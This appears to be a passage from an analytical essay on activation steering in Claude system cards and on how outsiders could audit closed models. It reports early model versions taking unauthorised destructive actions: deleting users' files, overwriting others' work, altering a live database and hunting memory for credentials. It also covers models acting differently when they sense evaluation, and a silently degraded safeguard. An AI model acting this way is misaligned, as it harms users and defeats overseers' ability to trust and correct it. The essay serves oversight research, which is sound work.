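The card also gives estimates of how often there was any evaluation awareness to suppress. In the audits, after the researchers removed scenarios that openly mentioned evaluation, 83.0% of the model's turns showed no sign of awareness, 7.6% showed some, and the rest were ambiguous. Most of the awareness was unstated. In 465 transcripts of employees using the model for coding, only about 0.3% of turns showed it. Of whole conversations, 71.3% contained no unstated awareness.

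These figures make the steering result harder to interpret. If most conversations contain no unstated awareness, suppressing it can change behaviour in only a minority of them, so either the effect in those was large or the vectors also acted in some other way. The measurement may also miss some awareness. A separate probe, built from the difference between average activations on test and non-test prompts, agreed only weakly with the verbal descriptions of the model's activations, so the two methods may measure partly different things.

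### Later Claude models

Claude Opus 4.7 seems to be an exception to the weak effects on deception seen in earlier models. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to review a draft of the alignment section of the Opus 4.7 system card. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, a blog post, quotes that review, which lists among its main concerns that suppressing evaluation awareness increased deception more than in recent earlier models. Since those earlier increases were small, the comparison alone doesn't show that the rise was large. A secondhand quotation also can't show whether random vectors had the same effect, and that question determined how to interpret the Opus 4.5 results.

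The summaries of some newer models' system cards give broad conclusions about awareness and behaviour. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions testing significantly more often than earlier models and that its internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes still takes reckless or destructive actions for a user, and that its activations indicate awareness that these actions are transgressive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, reports no new concerning alignment properties. None of these findings measure how strongly the models respond to steering.

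The sequence from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.7 therefore doesn't show that steering gets weaker or stronger as models improve. A small rise in misbehaviour could mean that the vector barely changed the model's awareness, or that the model behaves well even without that awareness. Stated awareness fell, so at least some vectors had their intended effect on the text the models produced. How much misbehaviour rises depends on the training and the scenarios as much as on the steering.

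### Persona and emotion vectors in Mythos Preview

The Mythos Preview card also contains the most direct test of persona vectors in a frontier model. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, early versions of the model sometimes took destructive actions that the user had not authorised. For example, they deleted files the user wanted to keep, overwrote another developer's work and altered a live database in response to a simple question.

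The researchers collected real transcripts in which this had happened and cut each one off just before the destructive action. They then had the model continue from that point many times while they steered it. They tried a large panel of vectors and found three groups with reliable effects:

| Vectors added | Deliberation before acting | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions, such as peaceful and relaxed | Less | More |
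| Negative emotions, such as frustration and paranoia | More | Fewer |
| Careful personas, such as perfectionist, cautious and analytical | More | Fewer |

The persona vectors for Mythos Preview came from a method that Anthropic's fellows had developed on small Qwen and Llama models. Adding a vector for caution made Mythos Preview act more cautiously. The general method therefore also worked on a far more capable model, and the test measured actions in realistic coding work rather than a judge's rating of short answers.

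To explain the less intuitive emotion result, Anthropic suggests that positive emotion vectors push the model to act at once, while negative ones push it to stop and think, as people in a low mood tend to ruminate. Unsteered transcripts fit this account. Positive emotion vectors were more active before destructive actions than before turns in which the model paused to think, while negative emotion and careful persona vectors were less active.

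The card shows the steering effect as a difference between two rates:

D = (rate when adding v) − (rate when subtracting v)

This measure makes up for part of what a random control would do. Suppose the usual rate of destructive actions is b, the vector's content changes it by e in one direction and −e in the other, and the disturbance of steering adds d either way. Then

D = (b + e + d) − (b − e + d) = 2e

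and the disturbance cancels. It cancels only if it is the same in both directions, which is not guaranteed. The difference also doesn't show whether adding the vector, subtracting it or both had an effect.

The researchers searched many vectors for ones with reliable effects, so the reported groups may have somewhat weaker effects in a fresh set of transcripts. Several vectors of the same kind moved behaviour in the same direction, which is reassuring because such a consistent pattern is less likely to arise by chance.

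### Features that backfire when amplified

Another experiment in the same card shows why testing only one steering strength can mislead. In one transcript, Mythos Preview lacked the credentials to complete a coding task and started searching the computer's memory for them. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active during the search. One would expect amplifying this feature to make the model search more.

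Moderate amplification strongly suppressed the search instead. The model often called the task unsafe and refused to continue. Subtracting the feature also reduced the search, but in that case the model tried to complete the task by ordinary means and never considered looking through memory. In some other scenarios, moderate amplification increased the bad behaviour, and only stronger amplification led to refusals. Anthropic notes that the suppression appeared well before the output became incoherent.

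The proposed explanation is that such features represent both the action and its wrongness. Weak steering makes the model consider the action, but as the strength increases, the sense of wrongness dominates and triggers a refusal. In support, the ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature were all negative and intense. The similarity was slight, though, with the top three ("hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged") having a cosine similarity of only 0.13 with the feature.

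The difference D would capture almost none of this feature's effect. If the model searched for credentials in 80% of unsteered runs and in 20% of runs after either adding or subtracting the feature, D would be zero even though both changes had a large effect. Testing only one steering strength could also lead to the wrong conclusion about whether the feature increases or decreases the behavior.

Mythos Preview abandoned the task, apparently because of what the added feature means, whereas a model showing steering resistance returns to the user's question. The result also differs from the usual pattern in small models, where stronger steering produces more of the target behaviour until the text degenerates. But those tests mostly counted mentions of a concept, which can increase even as the model becomes less willing to act on it. Small models might therefore show the same reversal in tests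 of actions.

Anthropic also found that the causal effects of individual features on behaviour often shifted during post-training. It found no clear correlation between those effects and changes in how active the features were. Its analyses of Mythos Preview's internals used various early versions of the model, so the results may not apply exactly to the final one. Such shifts limit transfer even between two versions of the same network, where width, layers and coordinates all match.

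### What each report discloses

| Experiment | Layer and strength | Random control | Loss of coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, evaluation awareness | Fixed multiple of the average norm for SAE features and one coefficient for contrastive vectors, tuned by trial and error | Ten random SAE features | A classifier identified garbled transcripts, and the analysis excluded them |
| Opus 4.5, evaluation awareness | Middle layer, 0.25 of the average norm | Random SAE features | Negligible at this strength |
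| Opus 4.6, evaluation awareness | All layers, 0.1 on a scale set at the middle layer | Neutral sentence pairs | Negligible at this strength |
| Mythos Preview, evaluation awareness | All layers, 0.1 on a scale set at the middle layer | Neutral sentence pairs | Negligible at this strength |
| Mythos Preview, destructive actions | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Mythos Preview, risky-code feature | An intermediate layer, range of strengths as fractions of the average norm | Not stated | Reversal appeared well before incoherence |

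The table has no column for model size because Anthropic doesn't publish parameter counts for these models. The evaluation-awareness experiments after Sonnet 4.5 are easier to interpret because they have stated steering strengths and better controls. The Sonnet 4.5 card gives percentages in its text, but the later cards mostly describe effects as "modest" or "moderate" and give the values in charts, which makes their effect sizes harder to quote.

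Persona vectors matter most for comparison with small open models, but they are described in the least detail. The layer and steering strength are not given, so readers cannot tell whether Mythos Preview needed stronger steering than Qwen2.5-7B or had a narrower range of usable strengths.

Measures of capability are also scarce. To check whether Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were deliberately underperforming, the researchers suppressed vectors for evaluation awareness and for refusal, then tested the steered models on two tasks from LAB-Bench, a multiple-choice test of practical biology. Accuracy didn't change significantly. This is also a small capability check, since it shows that the models kept this knowledge at about the highest steering strength the researchers considered usable. The test doesn't cover long reasoning or coding, where small errors can accumulate.

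### Comparison with small open models

The stated strengths fall within the range that researchers have used on smaller models. The 0.25 for Opus 4.5 is close to the relative strength of 0.20 in Raj's sweep of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. *From Behavior to Mechanism* used strengths up to about 0.99 in Llama-3.3-70B but didn't measure coherence, so the comparison doesn't show that Opus 4.5 loses coherence at a lower strength.

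Steering all layers is harder to compare. A strength of 0.1 turns the residual stream by only about 6 degrees at the middle layer if the vector is at right angles to it, but steering at other layers adds to this by an amount that depends on the number of layers and how similar the vectors are from one layer to the next. As a rough comparison, the four open models in the informal norm-based test collapsed at about 5% of the residual stream's norm at layers between 40% and 90% of depth, while Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview stayed coherent at about 10% of the middle layer's norm. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the usable range disappears in frontier models, because the directions differed and refusal vectors may be more disruptive than awareness vectors.

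Steering changed what the Claude models said about testing, and sometimes what they did, with little loss of coherence, unlike in the larger Gemma 3 models. But the Gemma test used steering to try to force a false answer to a factual question, and the later Claude experiments used steering strengths chosen to avoid garbled output. Both results can be right if behaviour is easier to steer than stored facts.

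Random vectors may have more effect in these tests than in most small-model experiments. In Raj's experiments, random vectors changed answers to fixed questions much less than real ones did. In Opus 4.5, random vectors sometimes changed the scores for sycophancy and deception about as much as the awareness vectors did. The most likely reason is that the tests measured different outcomes. A random vector rarely makes a model pick a particular answer, but it can easily make a free-text response a little less careful. A model that can detect an injected vector, as Opus 4.1 sometimes could, might also react to the steering itself.

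The reported Claude experiments steered models during text generation. They support the claim that persona vectors influence a frontier model's behaviour, but they don't test whether preventative steering, which adds a persona vector during training, would protect such a model.

### Testing a model and steering users' traffic

In the Claude experiments on evaluation awareness, researchers used steering to make a model less aware that it was being tested, or less cautious, to see what it would do. The steered model didn't need to be fit for release, so they could discard garbled transcripts, as they did for Sonnet 4.5, and choose a different steering strength for each experiment. A misleading result could still cause false confidence or needless alarm, but it would not directly change the answers users receive.

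Steering has to meet a stricter standard in a deployed product than in research. If a vector garbles 1% of responses, a researcher loses 1% of the data, but a service with a million requests a day gives users 10,000 broken answers daily. The developer also needs to know how the vector affects harmless requests, because most requests are harmless. The audits and honeypots provide little evidence about this, since they consist of situations chosen to bring out bad behaviour. Anthropic did steer real conversations in the public version of Claude 3 Sonnet with the amplified bridge feature, but that was a demonstration meant to produce strange answers.

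The persona experiment suggests that a developer could add a "cautious" vector to a coding assistant so that it deletes fewer files, but the Anthropic results don't establish that this would be worthwhile. The transcripts all led up to a destructive action, so they can't show how often a more cautious model would pause before a safe action or decline work the user wanted. Extra deliberation also takes time and computation. A developer would need to measure these drawbacks on ordinary coding tasks, and could reduce them with a method like activation capping.

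Training may achieve the same result without steering at run time. On the same transcripts, persona vectors linked to rigour were more active in the post-trained Mythos Preview than in its base model. Anthropic believes that overly aggressive and destructive actions are much rarer and less severe in the final version than in the versions it steered.

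## What outsiders can verify about steering in closed models

The Claude results come almost entirely from Anthropic's own reports. The company chose the vectors, ran the tests and decided which numbers to publish, and outsiders can't repeat the work unless it gives them access to the activations. Even someone who has the weights would find it hard to tell whether steering is switched on in a product.

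### What each level of access can test

An ordinary user sees only the text of the answers. Some developers also return token probabilities, which are more sensitive because weak steering can change many of them without changing a word of the answer. An auditor can learn more by designing an experiment for the developer to run. With supervised access to activations, the auditor can run their own code on the developer's machines to read and alter the activations, without receiving a copy of the weights. Someone with the full weights doesn't need the developer's cooperation.

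Anyone with a model's activations can compute a vector "for" honesty by subtracting one average activation from another, so the existence of such a vector means little by itself. The useful claims are that adding it changes honesty by a certain amount, and by more than a random vector of the same length would. Whether a company adds the vector when processing customers' requests is a separate question, because that depends on the serving software as well as the model.

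| Access | A working vector exists | Effect size | Specificity against random vectors | Active in a product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Only if the developer offers a steered version | Same condition | Only if it also offers randomly steered versions | No, though behaviour may visibly change |
| Token probabilities | Same as for text, with fewer samples | Same | Same | No, though small changes are easier to see |
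| Experiments run by the developer | Yes, if the auditor trusts the results | Same condition | Same condition | On the developer's word |
| Supervised access to activations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if access covers the live serving system |
| Full weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Token probabilities would be particularly useful if a developer let auditors vary the coefficient. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, steering multiplies each token's probability p(z) by exp(αM(z)) and divides by a common factor S. If p′(z) is the steered probability, then

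log(p′(z) / p(z)) = αM(z) − log S

The auditor could see which tokens the vector favours and check that doubling the steering strength α doubles the gap between any two tokens' log ratios. In real models the gap only approximately doubles, and an ordinary user can't set α.

An auditor can also make developer-run experiments fairly hard to bias by writing the prompts, fixing the steering strengths in advance and supplying the random seeds for the control vectors, so the developer can't pick weak controls. A steering vector with no special effect would have the largest effect about 1 time in 20 when compared with 19 random vectors of equal length, and 1 time in 100 when compared with 99. The auditor still has to trust that the developer ran the code as written.

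### The invisible safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Possible steering in a live product became a public controversy in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. It has the same weights as Mythos 5, which only a small group of vetted partners can use, but Fable 5 is open to everyone and has extra safeguards. When a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), the older Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told.

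The original system card of 9 June also described a safeguard that users would not see. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) quotes the passage in full. The safeguard covered requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as building pretraining pipelines or designing specialised chips. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of added or selected weights. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

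Anthropic did not want to speed up rival developers whose safeguards might be weaker than its own. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but the ban would not stop companies willing to break it.

Many researchers objected, mostly to the secrecy. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who called degrading machine-learning work without telling the user "shockingly hostile". In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Willison (2026) disliked the idea of a model silently corrupting its answers to slow research that conflicted with Anthropic's goals.

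*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues in more detail that researchers couldn't tell whether the safeguard would affect them, because work on frontier models overlaps heavily with safety research. Several of the author's friends were reluctant to use Fable as a result. Users had helped Anthropic fix oversensitive classifiers by reporting wrongly blocked requests, but they couldn't report mistakes they couldn't see. The safeguard's scope could also grow without anyone noticing. The launch announcement listed the visible safeguards but not this one.

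The same post gives a plausible reason for secrecy. Some automated attacks on safeguards try many prompts and learn from which ones the classifier blocks. A slightly worse answer is hard to score, so the attacker learns less from it than from a visible refusal. The author wonders why, if this reasoning is sound, Anthropic did not also hide its cybersecurity safeguard.

Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that invisible safeguards could be targeted more narrowly and released sooner, with very few false positives, while visible ones had to withstand probing. Anthropic called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. When a request triggers the classifier, users can now see that it goes to Opus 4.8, or, if they use the API, they receive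 a reason for the refusal.

Anthropic revised the card on 11 June. According to the changelog, Anthropic described the safeguard in section 1.5 differently and removed a footnote about the alignment of models running the earlier version. The changelog also describes the safeguard as no longer different in nature from Fable 5's others. It does not identify the method Anthropic used before the change.

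### Why the wording and the text leave the method open

The original sentence doesn't establish that Anthropic steered Fable 5. "Such as" introduces examples, and "or" allows any one of them, so the sentence would be true if the company had used only fine-tuning, only altered prompts, a mixture that varied between requests, or a method not listed.

Readers nonetheless drew firmer conclusions. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the card, describes an announced plan to modify queries and use steering. Engadget reported that Fable 5 had quietly sent requests to a lesser model and that the documentation hadn't disclosed the restriction. Both claims conflict with the original card, in which Anthropic disclosed the safeguard and wrote that Fable 5 would not fall back to another model.

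Anthropic was able to use steering. The same card describes experiments in which researchers steered Mythos 5 to suppress its awareness of being evaluated and of being graded. But those were research runs, and they don't show whether Anthropic used steering in the system it deployed to customers.

Users' transcripts could not settle the matter either. Steering and fine-tuning can be the same calculation. Suppose fine-tuning trains a single vector b that the model adds to the residual stream after layer 30:

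h′ = h + b

Steering at that layer gives h′ = h + αv. If the model's built-in bias b equals αv, the steered model and the model with the bias have identical later activations and token probabilities on every prompt. Nobody could distinguish them from any amount of text or from recorded activations. Only the serving code and the stored weights would show whether the vector was part of the model or added by the software during a run.

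Other kinds of fine-tuning would produce different outputs, but an outsider could recognise them only by knowing what each method does to Fable 5. A modified prompt might occasionally leave a trace, for example if the model quoted an instruction that the user hadn't written. Without such a trace, a weak answer could come from any of the three methods or from an ordinary mistake.

Even showing that some safeguard was active would take a lot of data. Suppose Fable 5 normally solves a certain engineering task 60% of the time and the safeguard reduces this to 50%. A tester would need about 385 attempts with the safeguard and 385 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Most users had no access to a version without the safeguard. A partner with access to Mythos 5 might have been able to run the comparison, if the safeguard didn't apply there,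 but would have learned only that performance fell.

A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that, after the policy changed, their request about possibly incorrect mathematics in a machine-learning paper went to Opus 4.8. The work was good enough that they would not have noticed the switch without the notification. One might expect a switch to a different model to be easier to spot than modest steering of the same model.

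Asking a model whether it is being steered is no substitute for access to its internals. Even Claude Opus 4.1 usually failed to detect and name injected concepts when Lindsey asked about them. A user could ask Fable 5 the same thing, but a classifier that looks for work on frontier models might not flag the question, and the safeguard would then be off when the model answered.

### What outside testers have seen

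Developers have long let some outsiders test their models before release. For Mythos 5, Anthropic gave external evaluators different versions, including ones without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Testers can learn much more about dangerous capabilities from those versions than from the public product. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the model's cyber capabilities, the robustness of its safeguards, its alignment and how well monitors could follow its reasoning. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested its ability to do AI research. None of these tests was an independent check of the steering results, and a tester who receives only a model's answers still has text-level access, even if the model lacks the refusal training.

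In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go further by embedding evaluators in their companies with access like an employee's. On 18 September Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as a partner. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

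METR was the first to receive employee-like access at Anthropic. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute. There are also two lower tiers of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's risk report, needs approval before it publishes.

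Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits to METR. The published terms don't mention activations. If the risk teams' tools include steering, METR may be able to repeat an evaluation-awareness experiment with its own controls. But raw activations reveal some of the architecture. The length of a residual-stream vector is the model's width, and the number of separate recordings can reveal how many layers it has. Anthropic would therefore have to make an exception or provide tools that return only processed results, such as projections.

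METR could send its own prompts through the public product, but the ban on customer data kept it from searching users' conversations to see how often a hidden intervention had changed the answer.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what they may receive, which includes model checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment. The assignments are narrow:

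| Assessor | Task | Access and reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, selected models and checkpoints, two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Relevant checkpoints, model outputs and monitoring records from that run |
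| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, selected models and test results, no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs by analysing model internals | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

These details come from thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which concludes that the partners are good but their access is nothing like an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, made the same complaint about access in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who hasn't been approved in advance.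 OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Goodfire's work is the closest to an audit of steering, because the firm specialises in interpreting models' internals. It is also the least independent of the four in purpose, since it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi compares it to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

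One claim Apollo will assess is that strong evaluations do not elicit attempts to subvert control. If Apollo could run a checkpoint freely, it could use steering to suppress the model's evaluation awareness and see whether the claim still held. OpenAI says it will provide checkpoints and computing resources for independent tests, but doesn't say whether assessors may alter activations.

### What the accord and the law require

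The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI cites as one reason for its programme, sets no minimum level of access to a model's internals. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the accord's commitments as voluntary. Companies agreed to monitor their systems' capabilities and behaviour, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. A company could plausibly meet these commitments with an auditor who only reads documents and tests the finished product.

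The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Commission could argue that this covers activations, but the article doesn't mention them. The article also doesn't require developers to open their models to routine independent audits.

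### The case for white-box audits

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that testing only a model's inputs and outputs can't support strong conclusions about its safety. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, and good behaviour on those may not carry over to the rest. Access to a model's weights or activations (white-box access) lets the auditor search for failures more efficiently, for example by using gradients to find harmful inputs or by perturbing activations directly. It also lets the auditor look for the cause of a failure.

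Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor with only text access can't study the parts of a system separately, and this applies closely to Fable 5. The product that answered users in June included a classifier and an intervention as well as the model. A poor answer could have come from any of the three, and a good answer on a harmless topic was no evidence about the intervention because the classifier hadn't triggered it. Casper and colleagues also call for documentation, training details and internal test results, which they call outside-the-box access. For Fable 5, a log of which interventions ran on which requests would have been more useful than the activations.

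The strongest objection is that every form of access could leak information. Reuters reported, in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, that Anthropic and OpenAI feared embedded evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The two sides also argue over redactions, because the same information can be both commercially sensitive and relevant to risk.

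Theft of the weights is the most serious version of this concern. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic judged that a determined, highly capable state attacker could have a significant chance of reaching the model's unprotected biological capabilities, for instance by stealing the weights. Someone with the weights could remove every safeguard and keep using the model indefinitely. The risk of theft is a good reason not to send auditors copies of the weights, but a weaker reason to refuse them supervised access. Casper and colleagues propose ways for auditors to run white-box methods without holding the weights, including restricted interfaces and secure facilities on the developer's premises, backed by legal agreements.

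A steering audit suits this arrangement because its results fit in small files. A steering vector for one layer of Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 16 KB, and the model's weights are roughly 8.5 million times larger. The auditor doesn't need a copy of the vector, because a table of steering strengths, behaviour scores and random controls would be enough to test most of the steering claims in Anthropic's system cards. Full activation recordings are much larger and reveal more, so the developer could keep those on its own machines.

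Most of the settings that readers need are ratios. Developers could publish a relative strength of 0.25 without revealing the length or width of the residual stream, and a relative depth of 60% without revealing the number of layers. They could also publish the number of random controls without disclosing the model's architecture. Trade secrecy therefore doesn't easily explain why the layer and strength are missing for Mythos Preview's persona vectors.

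The case for secrecy is stronger when the finding itself is valuable to competitors. In November METR published an analysis of how fast Anthropic's research was progressing, based on internal data and interviews. Anthropic redacted much of it. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, conceded in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would help others go faster. Publishing a method that makes steering much more effective might raise the same problem, but publishing the size of an effect on sycophancy probably wouldn't.

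The choice of auditor also matters because developers still pick their own. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a framework that defines four levels of assurance for audits of frontier developers. The framework comes from AVERI, an institute founded by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage. A common scale would let readers see whether the auditor behind an "independent assessment" of steering repeated the experiment or read the developer's summary of it.

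### Checking what a served model runs

An auditor with a research copy of a model could confirm every steering result in its system card and still not know how the model behaves for customers, because the company can add an intervention in the software that serves the model to them. The company can apply that intervention to only a few requests and remove it the next day.

Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* uses Fable 5 to warn that rules about training aren't enough. Claude's constitution, which sets out the behaviour Anthropic trains for, tells Claude to be open about any way it fails to help and not to underperform deceptively. The June safeguard plausibly pushed the deployed system in the opposite direction without any change to the constitution. Forethought worries that a company could make a model less honest on one sensitive subject or for one group of users, and that governments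 could pressure companies to do this.

Forethought recommends that companies pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that degrade or alter answers for particular requests, that they prominently describe the interventions they do disclose, and that employees treat a secret violation as grounds for whistleblowing. It also proposes a "system spec" that would hold the whole deployed system to the standard companies now set for the model. Forethought accepts that these promises give only weak protection until third parties can verify them.

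An auditor could check a closed model for undeclared steering by rerunning a sample of real requests. The developer would declare which version of the weights and serving software it uses, and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log of requests and answers so that any later change to the log could be detected. The auditor would pick logged requests at random, run them through the declared system and compare the token probabilities, which an undeclared steering vector would usually shift. The comparison could run automatically on the developer's machines, so that the auditor wouldn't have to read private conversations.

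If a share f of requests received an undeclared intervention, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of n is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If an intervention affected 0.03% of requests, as Anthropic estimated for Fable 5, a random sample of 10,000 requests would have about a 95% chance of including an affected one. If it targeted a single person who sends one request in ten million, the chance would be 0.1%. Random checks would therefore detect a broad policy but not narrow targeting. Letting users submit their own conversations for checking would help detect narrow targeting.

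Such a system would be hard to build. The same model can return slightly different probabilities depending on how the server groups requests, so the checker would have to tolerate small differences, and a weak intervention might go undetected. The check would also show only whether the developer runs what it has described. It would pass any declared intervention, and people would still have to decide whether the description was acceptable.

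Auditors also need to stop developers from treating test prompts differently, and one option is to hide the prompts. MINT Research quotes a post by Google DeepMind staff about an evaluation arrangement in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Hiding the prompts would make it harder for a developer to switch off a steering intervention during an audit, although a classifier that reacted to a prompt's subject would still work as usual.

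### Open-weight replication as a substitute

Researchers without access to a closed model can test the method by repeating an experiment on an open-weight one. Lederman and Mahowald's replication showed that models outside the Claude family can sometimes report an injected vector. No result from those models could confirm or refute the success rate of Opus 4.1, because the models differ in training as well as size.

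Replication in open models is better at revealing weak controls in a closed-model experiment than at confirming its reported numbers. In the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, for example, some steering vectors were longer than their random controls. Researchers could build vectors the same way in an open model and test random vectors at both lengths. If the longer random vectors also caused misbehaviour, the published control would look inadequate. If they didn't, the difference in length would be a smaller concern for Sonnet 4.5, but would still be a concern.

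Developers could make these comparisons more informative by also running their pipeline on an open-weight model and publishing the prompts, code and results for that model. Outsiders could then repeat the open-model experiment exactly. Matching results would show that the pipeline works as described and that the developers reported its results accurately. Readers would still have to trust the developers about the closed model, but would no longer have to wonder whether an error in the shared code had produced that result.
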